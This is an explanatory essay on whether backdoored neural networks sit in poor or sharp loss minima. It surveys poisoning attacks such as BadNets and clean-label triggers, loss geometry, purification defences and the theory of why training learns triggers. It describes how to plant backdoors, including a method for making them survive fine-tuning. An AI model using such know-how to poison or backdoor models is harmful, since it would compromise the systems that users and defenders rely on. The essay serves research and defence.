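# Do backdoors in neural networks sit in poor local minima?

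## Backdoors, loss landscapes and the terms of the question

A backdoor is a behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, word or condition. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger appears it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. Early work dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and much of the evidence still comes from them. Later work, such as the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, extended the idea to language models.

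Some researchers think that a backdoored network is badly trained, in the sense that training has settled on a poor set of weights and moving to a better set removes the backdoor. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of how a backdoor gets into a network, and a little geometry.

### How an attacker puts a backdoor in

The standard backdoor attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The customer specifies the architecture and accepts the trained network if it is accurate enough on labelled images the customer has kept back. A dishonest trainer can therefore change only the weights, and must find ones that pass this test but make the network misbehave on other inputs.

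The trainer does it by poisoning the data. He picks a random fraction of the training images, copies them, pastes the trigger onto each copy, gives the copies whatever label he wants the network to output, and adds them to the training set. Then he trains in the usual way. Nothing in the training algorithm singles out the poisoned copies; they are just more examples to fit. (In some runs Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the batch size before the training error would converge, which is worth remembering in a discussion of optimisation.)

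On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single pixel. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits failed to get the attacker's label. They then trained a detector for American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. A Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office had the same effect.

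Two numbers describe such a result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing clean accuracy. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, adds a third measure, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original, correct class. This share can be low even when the ASR is near zero, because the model may assign a triggered stop sign to a class that is neither correct nor the attacker's target, such as a warning sign.

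BadNets is the simplest of a large family of attacks. Wu and colleagues test attacks in which poisoned examples make up 0.1% to 10% of the data. In some of the attacks they list, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, and in others the attacker controls the whole training procedure and learns the trigger and the weights together.

Backdoors can also outlast some retraining. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored American sign detector, replaced and retrained its last few layers on clean Swedish signs, and left the earlier layers unchanged. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. When they did the same with an American network that had no backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had weakened but survived, and a theory of backdoors ought to explain this persistence through later training.

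### Loss, minima and basins

Training uses a loss L(θ), a single number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on a set of labelled examples. For classifiers, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label in the dataset. An example's loss is about 0.01 if the network gives that label a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The loss is computed from the dataset's label even when that label is wrong, so a poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" raises the loss when the network correctly calls it a stop sign.

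It helps to picture each setting of the weights as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. Gradient descent walks downhill on this map. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each update moves the weights a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

The number α is the learning rate. In practice, programs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

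A local minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest loss of any setting. A basin is a connected region of low loss around a minimum. Nobody checks these conditions exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers use looser definitions. For example, *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) counts any weights as a minimiser for a dataset if their loss on it is below a small threshold.

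In large networks, minima mostly form continuous sets, such as curves, rather than single lowest points in separate valleys. For example, a toy network with two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab − 1)² has zero loss wherever ab = 1. Its minima form a curve that includes (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1). The curve has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and any path between them crosses a point where ab = 0 and the loss is 1.

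In real networks too, different weights can produce the same outputs. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves every output unchanged. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, use such symmetries to count the connected pieces of the set of minima. For a linear network with l layers and invertible weight matrices, there are 2^(l−1) pieces, which gives the two branches of the toy example when l = 2. If each layer has at least two neurons, reordering the neurons is enough to bring any two minima into the same piece.

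There is also a counting argument. Each training example imposes conditions on the weights, and if there are more weights than conditions, some freedom remains. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that with n weights and d data points, where n is larger than d, the global minima usually form a surface of n − d dimensions. A network with several outputs has to satisfy one condition per output per example. CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so it imposes 500,000 conditions, and a network with a million weights would have half a million directions in which the weights could move without changing the loss. This is a guide more than a theorem about actual classifiers. The version in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) assumes smooth units and a squared-error loss, may need a tiny change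 to the data, and does not guarantee that a perfect solution exists.

The evidence that the minima are connected comes from experiments, since dimension alone does not show it. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from different random starting points, ten for each architecture. They linked pairs of trained networks with a chain of intermediate weight settings, then adjusted the chain to make the loss along it as low as they could. The training loss along the final chains stayed almost the same as at the ends. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) independently found that a path with a single bend is often enough to connect two minima at low loss. The existence of such low-loss paths is called mode connectivity.

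The networks at the two ends of such a path can behave differently. In Draxler and colleagues' experiments with residual and densely connected networks, the sets of test images that networks at two minima misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. Low loss along a path constrains the networks' behavior only on the examples used to compute the loss. If none of those examples contain the trigger, low loss doesn't determine how the networks respond to it.

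### Curvature

At a minimum the ground is level, so the gradient says nothing about how steeply the sides rise. That information is in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Consider a loss with two weights again:

L(a, b) = 50a² + 0.5b²

The minimum is at a = b = 0. The second derivative is 100 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b, and the mixed derivatives are zero, so the Hessian is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. These entries are its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions. Its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is 101. A step of 0.1 from the minimum along the a axis raises the loss by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The same step along the b axis raises it by 0.005, a hundred times less. In general, a short step of length s from a minimum, along a direction with eigenvalue λ, raises the loss by about ½λs².

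Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly, and flatness is its opposite. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian determines how much the loss rises for the worst small step. The trace divided by the number of weights determines the average rise over random directions. In the example, a random step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.25. A network can have a large top eigenvalue and still be flat in almost every direction, so papers often report both numbers.

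Curvature also affects how quickly gradient descent makes progress in each direction. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on this loss takes a straight to zero and shrinks b by only 1%. With any learning rate above 0.02, a overshoots zero by more at each step and training diverges. A learning rate can therefore be too large for one direction while progress in another is still slow.

The full Hessian of a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries, so researchers estimate its largest eigenvalue and trace without writing it out. They also have to choose which examples to compute the loss on. This choice matters a great deal for backdoors, because the loss around the same weights can be flat on clean images and steep on poisoned ones. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate each model's sharpness separately on clean and poisoned images.

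### Interpolation, fine-tuning and sharpness-aware minimisation

Linear interpolation compares two trained networks by mixing their weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and measuring the loss at (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ for values of t between 0 and 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks have linear mode connectivity. This is a stronger condition than being connected by a curved low-loss path, and networks trained from separate random starts usually don't meet it. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Garipov and colleagues measured a test error of up to 90% halfway along the straight line, the same as guessing among ten classes. Zhao and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, note that networks are linearly connected if they start from the same pretrained weights or share a short period of training at the beginning, but that this does not always hold outside computer vision.

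Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, typically on a smaller dataset. As a defence against backdoors, plain fine-tuning uses clean, correctly labelled examples and an ordinary optimiser. The defender seldom has much data; in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the defender has 5% of the training set. Plain fine-tuning is the simplest form of purification, which is further training or pruning that aims to remove a backdoor while keeping accuracy on clean inputs.

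*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. Ordinary training minimises the loss at the current weights, whereas SAM minimises the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them. Each SAM update computes the gradient at the current weights, steps a distance ρ uphill along it, computes a second gradient there, and uses that second gradient to update the original weights.

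Suppose a network's loss is 50a² + 0.5b² around one minimum and 0.5a² + 0.5b² + 0.01 around another. Ordinary training favours the first, where the loss reaches zero. Within a distance of ρ = 0.1, the worst loss is 0.5 around the first minimum and 0.015 around the second, so SAM favours the second. Foret and colleagues designed SAM to lower error on new images, and it did, for example from 2.2% to 1.6% for one network on CIFAR-10. Backdoor researchers adopted it later.

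### The question

"Bad local minimum" has an older meaning in optimisation: a place where training gets stuck although much lower loss exists elsewhere. Whether large networks have such places at all is one of the questions in the theoretical literature that *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) surveys. In the debate about backdoors "bad" usually means "sharp", and the two meanings can come apart, since a minimum can be sharp and have the lowest possible loss. It is better to split the question into three:

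1. Does a backdoor result from optimisation ending in a bad place, so that a better optimiser with the same poisoned data would have avoided it?
2. Is the place where a backdoored model ends up sharper than the place where a clean model does?
3. Does its sharpness explain why the backdoor persists through further training, or why it vanishes?

Answering yes to the second question would not answer the other two. Poisoning could make a minimum sharper as a side effect, and the backdoor could survive or disappear for an unrelated reason.

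*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) claims that backdoored models reach sharper minima and that moving them to smoother ones removes the backdoor. The same group developed this claim in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024). If it is right, a defender with a few clean images and no knowledge of the trigger can remove a backdoor by moving the model to a smoother minimum. Otherwise, the model may still have its backdoor after the move.

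## Which loss a backdoored model could be a poor minimum of

A set of weights is a minimum only with respect to a particular loss, and a backdoored network can be evaluated on at least four. The same weights can do very well on one loss and very badly on another. The claim that backdoored networks sit in "bad local minima" is therefore ambiguous until we specify both the loss and what "bad" means.

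### Four losses for one network

Take a training set in which a fraction r of the images carry the trigger. Write x for an image and y for its correct label, T(x) for the image with the trigger pasted on, and t for the label the attacker wants. Let ℓ be the cross-entropy on a single example, which is the −log p defined earlier, taken for the stated label. The four losses are:

- Clean loss: L_clean(θ) = mean of ℓ(θ; x, y) over the ordinary images
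- Backdoor loss: L_backdoor(θ) = mean of ℓ(θ; T(x), t) over the triggered images
- Poisoned training loss: L_poisoned(θ) = (1 − r) L_clean(θ) + r L_backdoor(θ)
- Corrected loss: L_corrected(θ) = (1 − r) L_clean(θ) + r × mean of ℓ(θ; T(x), y) over the triggered images

Training minimises the poisoned loss, often with a small added penalty on large weights. The corrected loss uses the same images but gives the triggered ones their correct labels. Karim and colleagues argue that a network trained this way would have no backdoor, because it would treat the trigger as another harmless variation in the images.

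Some invented numbers make the contrast concrete. Suppose there are 50,000 training images, and 5,000 of them carry the trigger and the attacker's label. Suppose also that a network has a cross-entropy of 0.01 on any image whose label it fits, and 6.9 on any triggered image whose label it contradicts, which corresponds to giving that label a probability of 0.001. Compare a backdoored model with a clean model that ignores the trigger:

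| Loss (illustrative) | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Backdoor loss | 0.01 | 6.9 |
| Poisoned training loss | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Corrected loss | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The 0.70 is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 6.9. Training succeeded at its objective, and the backdoored model is poor only under a loss that was not used in training. A better optimiser with the same data would not have avoided the backdoor, because an optimiser that stopped at 0.70 when it could reach 0.01 would be worse.

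No network can do very well on both the poisoned and the corrected loss. The probabilities that it gives to t and y for one triggered image add up to at most 1. So if a is the cross-entropy for the attacker's label and b the cross-entropy for the correct one, and the two labels differ, then

e^(−a) + e^(−b) ≤ 1

With a = 0.01, b has to be at least 4.6. The clean loss and the backdoor loss concern different inputs, so a low value of one doesn't force the other to be high. In fact, a low poisoned loss keeps both low. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical paper on backdoor attacks, splits the expected loss into a benign part and a poisoned part that is never negative, so the benign part can't exceed the total. The same reasoning applied to the table gives a clean loss of at most 0.01/0.9 ≈ 0.011 and a backdoor loss of at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

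The corrected loss is the only loss in the table that is worse for the backdoored model, but the model is probably not at a minimum of it. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the network's score for the labelled class is the predicted probability minus 1. This is about −0.01 for an image the network fits, and −0.999 for a triggered image with its correct label restored. Under the corrected loss, all 5,000 triggered images therefore have large gradients with respect to the network's scores, so the backdoored model will normally be on a slope. Karim and colleagues, who compute their Hessian with correct labels on every image, describe the loss gradient on triggered images as high.

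Real networks come close to matching the table. In Karim and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned, the BadNets attack had an ASR of 100%, and the network classified none of the triggered images correctly. Its clean accuracy was 93.0%, against 95.2% for a benign network, so the clean losses in the two columns would differ slightly. Their results after purification also show that a high backdoor loss does not imply a low corrected loss. For SIG, an attack that overlays a wave pattern on the image, their method reduced the ASR to below 1%, but the purified network classified only 55% of triggered images correctly.

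The table also depends on the attacker changing labels. In a clean-label attack, he adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so t equals y throughout the training set and the poisoned and corrected losses on that set are equal. A model that ignores the trigger can then fit the training data too, as long as the images remain recognisable. The backdoored model no longer has the lower loss, and which of the two models emerges depends on the path the optimiser takes. If the optimiser ever causes a backdoor, it is most likely to do so in this case. Clean-label attacks also seem to need a higher poisoning rate. Karim and colleagues raised it from 10% to 80% for the two they tried on CIFAR-10.

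### Four meanings of "poor"

Even after the loss is specified, "poor" is ambiguous. It could mean that the minimum has a higher loss, is sharper, generalises worse, or is one that the weights cannot leave during later training.

Some networks have minima that are poor in the older sense, meaning that the same loss is much lower elsewhere. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) constructs one for a ReLU network and data that a flat plane could separate perfectly. On at least half of the examples, every unit outputs zero, and small changes to the weights don't change that. The network classifies the rest correctly by a wide enough margin that they don't contribute to the gradient either. The gradient is therefore zero, and the loss is stuck above ½. The paper also gives an example in which SGD very probably ends in a local minimum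 if the network is small enough, and very probably reaches a global minimum if it is large enough.

To show that a backdoor is a failure of this kind, someone would have to retrain on the same poisoned data, reach a clearly lower poisoned loss, and find no backdoor. Cross-entropy can't go below zero, so if a backdoored network already fits nearly all of its clean and triggered images, its loss can hardly fall further. This argument doesn't cover networks that lack the capacity to fit both. For attacks that change labels, this meaning of a poor minimum seems very unlikely to apply, because the clean model has the higher poisoned loss.

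The claim that backdoored models sit in sharper minima is harder to dismiss. A fair test needs one named loss, one measure of sharpness, and pairs of networks that differ only in whether their training data was poisoned. It also needs a correction for scale, because rescaling ReLU layers, as described earlier, changes the measured sharpness but not the outputs. Tan, Gascón and colleagues make this correction in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) by letting each weight move in proportion to its size. They trained one VGG-16 network on clean CIFAR-10 images and another with 1% BadNets poison, then measured both on the clean training set. The two had the same clean accuracy, but the backdoored one was about 1.7 times as sharp.

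Tan and colleagues also propose their own measure, which differed between the two networks by a factor of about 16. To compute it, they take ten SAM-style steps from the trained weights, each on a small random batch, and record how much the sharpness fluctuates relative to the loss. Both results support the idea that poisoning has a detectable effect on the clean loss, but they come from a single pair of networks. The 1.7 figure is also based on the size of the gradient rather than on second derivatives, so a network that had stopped a little short of a minimum on the clean images would score as sharp too. If well-matched pairs showed no difference, or if the backdoored networks were flatter, that would count against the claim.

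The shape of a loss landscape also depends on which variables the loss is a function of. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), on detecting backdoors in models that link images with text, studies the loss as a function of an input feature that the detector optimises, rather than the weights. It finds smooth, bowl-shaped landscapes for backdoored models and irregular ones for benign models. This doesn't contradict a finding that the loss is sharp in the weights, but the two results would seem to conflict if both were described only as facts about "the loss landscape".

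A minimum is poor in the statistical sense if the network does well on its training data and badly on new data. The generalisation gap is the average loss on fresh examples from the same source minus the average loss on the training set. Tan and colleagues note that a backdoor may not increase this gap, because triggered inputs can come from outside the source of ordinary data. If one counts triggered inputs anyway, the answer again depends on the labels. The backdoor generalises extremely well under the attacker's labels, since the trigger works on test images the network has never seen, but the network gets nearly all of those images wrong under the correct labels.

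The remaining measure is accuracy on clean test images. Across the attacks that Karim and colleagues ran at a 10% poison rate, it was between 88.3% and 94.1%, compared with 95.2% for the benign network. For BadNets it fell to 85.1% when half of the images were poisoned. Some of this drop may come from having fewer correct examples to learn from, because triggered images replace clean ones in their set-up. A better comparison would be with a benign network trained only on the remaining clean images. If the backdoored network still did worse, the poisoning itself would have damaged generalisation.

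Finally, a poor minimum may be a trap that later training fails to escape. Whether it is one depends on the training as much as on the minimum, because weights that stay put under fine-tuning with a small learning rate may move away under a large one. A defender can test for a trap by continuing training in a stated way and checking whether the backdoor loss stays low. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, ran this test on a ResNet18 network with an ordinary BadNets backdoor. They fine-tuned it on clean data and then measured losses along the straight line between the weights before and after. The clean loss stayed level, but the loss on triggered images rose and the ASR fell to nearly zero, so the backdoor was not a trap for that defence.

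Pham and colleagues then set out to build a backdoored network that would trap fine-tuning. They trained on the poisoned data with SAM, which favors flat regions of the loss, and continued on clean data with a lower learning rate and an extra loss term to preserve the backdoor. When they fine-tuned this network as a defender would, the ASR stayed high all along the line between the weights before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning stayed trapped in a flat region.

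Other things being equal, a sharp minimum is easier to leave than a flat one. Gradient descent diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the limit was 0.02 in the earlier example with curvature 100. A learning rate of 0.1 would push the weights out of that minimum but leave them in one with curvature 1. Someone who calls backdoored minima "bad" both because they are sharp and because networks get stuck in them is making two claims, and the first makes the second less likely.

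*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act from rewards. Backdoor attacks widened the gap between the highest and lowest loss sharpness during training by 635%, though this doesn't mean the final minimum was sharper. The paper also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors flat minima. When an attacker planted a backdoor in an already trained agent, using SAM raised the attack success rate (ASR) on robotic tasks from 0.178 to 0.326. With attacks during training from scratch, SAM left the ASR almost unchanged. These experiments used SAM while planting the backdoor, not while removing it. Still, they make it hard to equate a sharp minimum with one where training gets stuck.

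### A real case of bad minima

Networks can end up in minima that are clearly bad. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such minima on purpose by corrupting the starting point of training. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorised them as fully as it could, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the correct labels.

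With plain SGD, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy from both an ordinary random start and the corrupted one, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% from the corrupted one. On CIFAR-100, the corrupted start lowered some networks' test accuracy by up to 40%. These were effectively global minima of the training loss, since the networks fitted every correct training label, but they were bad minima because the networks did poorly on new images from the same source.

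Plain SGD had barely moved the weights from the corrupted start. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of weights, divided by the magnitude of the second set. The ResNet18 moved 0.95 from a random start to fit the training images, but only 0.21 from the corrupted start. That was just far enough to fit the correct labels, and most of the nonsense it had memorised apparently stayed.

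Liu and colleagues avoided the damage by repeating the training with three standard additions: random crops and flips of the images, a penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Test accuracy was then 95.3% from both starts. Any one addition helped a great deal, and any two brought the results from the two starts within a percentage point of each other. With all three, the distance between the corrupted starting weights and the final weights was 12.4 times the size of the final weights. The starting weights must therefore have been at least eleven times as large as the final ones, so much of the change was shrinkage.

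In an ordinary backdoor attack, the fault lies in some of the training labels rather than in the starting point. Liu and colleagues' final training data were correct, but the corrupted start led SGD to a bad solution when a good one fitted the same data equally well. Changing the training method was enough to reach the good one. With a backdoor, the clean model fits the training data less well, as the 0.70 in the table shows, so a better training method has no equally good clean solution to reach. Karim and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with momentum and a weight penalty, at the same settings that had undone the corrupted start for Liu and colleagues, and the backdoors still reached an ASR of 100% in most of the attacks. Liu and colleagues' networks also failed on ordinary test images, where a backdoored network mostly does well.

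The parallel is much closer when a defender trains the corrupted model on clean, correctly labelled data. The backdoored and clean models both have a loss of 0.01 on this data, whereas their losses differed during the attack. Plain SGD may therefore settle close to its starting weights, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

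## Why training finds the backdoor

A backdoored model fits poisoned data better than a clean one does, so a network that trains successfully should learn the backdoor along with its ordinary task. Backdoors should then appear reliably across training runs, as long as the model has enough capacity to learn them.

### Room for a second rule

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) work out when a model has that room. They consider classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1, and assume that some classifier in the available family labels every ordinary input correctly. The learner picks any classifier with the fewest errors on the training set. They assume nothing about how the learner finds it, so their results don't depend on an optimiser getting stuck.

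Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a linear classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every ordinary input has x₂ = 0 and x₁ between −1 and 1, and its correct label is the sign of x₁. The attacker takes inputs with negative x₁, sets x₂ to 1 as the trigger, and labels them +1. The weights (1, 0) classify every ordinary input correctly but every poisoned one incorrectly. The weights (1, 2) classify both kinds correctly, because w₂ has no effect on ordinary inputs and adds 2 to the score of a triggered one. A learner that minimises training error will therefore choose weights with a backdoor.

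The attack works because ordinary inputs leave a direction unused. Manoj and Blum show that if the ordinary inputs of a linear classifier occupy only s of d dimensions, an attacker can plant at least d − s backdoors at once. If d is large enough compared with s, even a random direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like.

For other families of classifiers, they define a quantity called memorisation capacity. Let h* be the correct classifier and D the distribution of ordinary inputs. Take k sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k, that don't overlap. The family can memorise these sets on top of h* if, for every choice of labels b₁ to b_k, it contains a classifier h with

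h(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and Pr[h(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from D

The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. In a backdoor attack, each set consists of the inputs you get by applying one permitted trigger to inputs from the class the attacker wants misclassified.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least 1, and that none exists if it is 0. When it is at least 1, the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples of order

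(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula. A fixed number of poisoned examples is enough even when they are a vanishing share of the training set.

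The capacity can be zero, as in Manoj and Blum's example of linear classifiers whose ordinary inputs fill a convex region, so that no direction is unused. But full coverage doesn't always protect against backdoors. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label switches 4 times, and the family of classifiers allows up to 10 switches. Giving one isolated point the wrong label takes two switches, so a classifier in the family can memorise at least three such points without measurably affecting its accuracy.

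Manoj and Blum don't compute the capacity of a deep network. But networks that can memorise random labels, as Liu and colleagues' networks did, presumably have plenty of spare capacity.

### Taking the room away

Limiting the size of the weights can remove the spare capacity. In the two-weight example, suppose the ordinary inputs closest to the boundary are at x₁ = ±0.5. If every training input must have a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and the weight vector can have length at most 2, then w₁ has to be 2 and w₂ has to be 0. This leaves no weight for the trigger, so the learner can't fit the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum prove a general version for triggers no longer than the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest ordinary input.

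Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied this effect in experiments. They trained classifiers to minimise

clean loss + β × backdoor loss + λ‖w‖²

and raised β from 0 to 1, so that the poisoned examples gradually came to count as much as the clean ones. The faster the loss on triggered test images falls as β rises, the more easily the model learns the backdoor.

At the start of this curve, when β rises slightly above zero, the weights move by −βH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the backdoor loss and H is the Hessian of the clean loss plus the penalty. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each component of g by the curvature in that direction, so the weights move furthest in directions where the clean loss is flat. In the two-weight example, the clean loss has no curvature along w₂, so the total curvature there is the penalty's 2λ. This is 20 with λ = 10 and 0.02 with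 λ = 0.01, so the same gradient moves w₂ a thousand times further in the second case.

Cinà and colleagues trained models to distinguish pairs of classes, such as 7 and 1 from MNIST or aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. They used support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which are much simpler than deep networks. For CIFAR-10, the inputs were features from an already trained network. They tried poison fractions of 1%, 10% and 20%, and for the linear models they varied the penalty strength λ from 0.001 to 10,000. Smaller penalties and more poison both made the backdoor easier to learn. With a strong enough penalty, the models ignored the backdoor while their clean accuracy remained high. Linear models needed larger weights to learn the backdoor, but the more flexible support vector machines needed almost no increase.

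These models have convex training losses, so every local minimum is also a global one. They learned backdoors anyway, so poor local minima can't be the reason. The strong penalty protected them by changing the objective, and therefore which weights minimize it. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so this rules out the explanation only for the simpler models.

### A trigger as an ordinary feature

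Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that even good training cannot, in general, filter out a trigger as an artefact, because nothing in the data distinguishes a trigger from a useful feature.

Two examples come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the training pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to label it "cat". The training pictures were fairly realistic and their labels were correct, so it is hard to say what a defence should have flagged. In the second, the researchers left the training data unchanged. Pasting a tennis ball into a picture still made a network label it "tennis ball", because the network had learned that feature from ordinary photographs.

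Khaddaj and colleagues then propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which would make detection possible. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more example with that feature to the training set changes the network's output on examples that have it. To estimate this, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images the attacker's label, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the modified training set. The more triggered images a network had in its half, the more confidently it gave the attacker's label to triggered images it hadn't trained on. Its outputs on clean images didn't change.

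The assumption initially held in seven of the eight experimental set-ups. In the exception, 5% of the data was poisoned, so a random half still contained about 1,250 triggered images. Adding more triggered images at that level made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. When the networks trained on 30% of the data instead, the assumption held in that set-up too. The networks had apparently needed far fewer than all the poisoned images to learn the backdoor fully.

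In one set-up with 1.5% of the training data poisoned, networks correctly classified 19.9% of triggered images. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the 10% of training images that their method ranked as most suspicious and trained again. Accuracy on triggered images rose to 85.1%, about the same as on clean images. The problem was in the data, since ordinary training produced a normal network once those images were removed.

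Their impossibility argument concerns datasets, though. It leaves open whether a backdoor has some recognisable effect on the weights, such as a sharper minimum.

### A race between the trigger and the features

The theory so far describes the best weights but not how training reaches them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies gradient descent in a two-layer network. Each image in the paper's model is a row of patches. One patch contains one of K useful features, and the others contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger and changes the label.

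Let n be the number of training images and p the number that carry the trigger. Write ‖v‖ for the size of the trigger, ‖u‖ for the size of a feature, and σ for the scale of the random starting weights. Early in training, the response of a unit to the trigger, g, grows at a rate of about (p/n)‖v‖² × g². It starts from about σ‖v‖. Growth of this kind is slow for a long time and then very fast, and the fast part comes after roughly 1/(rate constant × starting value). Leaving out the learning rate and other constants, the times that the network needs are:

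- for the trigger: n / (pσ‖v‖³)
- for the features: nK / ((n − p)σ‖u‖³)

A trigger twice as large is learned eight times as fast, because its response starts twice as large and grows at four times the rate. The number of features, K, matters because each useful feature appears in only n/K of the images, whereas the trigger appears in all p poisoned ones. With 10,000 images, 100 features and 100 poisoned images, a trigger the size of a feature would take about as long to learn as the features. Li and Liu prove that if features have size 1 and p‖v‖² is much larger than n/K, the trained network will very probably have both high clean accuracy and a high ASR. The proof assumes that the trigger does not overlap with the features and that the input has very many dimensions.

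In practice, networks often learn the backdoor faster than the clean task. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 under each of nine attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned, and tracked the loss on clean and triggered training images separately. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on triggered images than on clean ones during the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). For six of the attacks, including BadNets, the loss on triggered images was almost zero after two epochs. Because the network learns the backdoor so early, the backdoor probably doesn't depend on where training eventually settles.

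However, the wave-pattern attack SIG and two attacks that work through the network's internal features took longer than two epochs, although SIG still reached an ASR of 99.5%. Li and colleagues also warn that some triggered images have a high loss, which the average doesn't show. Li and Liu found much slower cases on MNIST. With 6,000 training images and 3% poison, the ASR wasn't consistently above 95% until epoch 64, but with 10% poison it took only 13 epochs. With 1% poison, the network never learned the backdoor, and the ASR ended at 0.3%. Clean accuracy was above 99% in all three cases, so a network can learn the ordinary task well and learn the backdoor much later or not at all. In the 3% case, further training on the poisoned data produced the backdoor.

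Li and colleagues used the speed difference to build a defence. For the first 20 epochs, their method pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5. Most clean examples stay near that level, while triggered ones fall below it. The method then selects the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and spends the remaining 80 epochs training the network to do badly on those and well on the rest. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 7.7%, compared with 97.7% after ordinary training, and clean accuracy was slightly higher. The method worked less well against some attacks, such as one that blends a second image into the picture (16.2%) and one that combines features of several classes (29.8%).

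At least 90% of the triggered images were still in the training set during those 80 epochs, with the attacker's labels. Li and colleagues therefore trained a nearly clean network on poisoned data, but they did it by replacing the poisoned training loss with one that penalises the backdoor, rather than by minimising the original loss better.

### A few hundred documents

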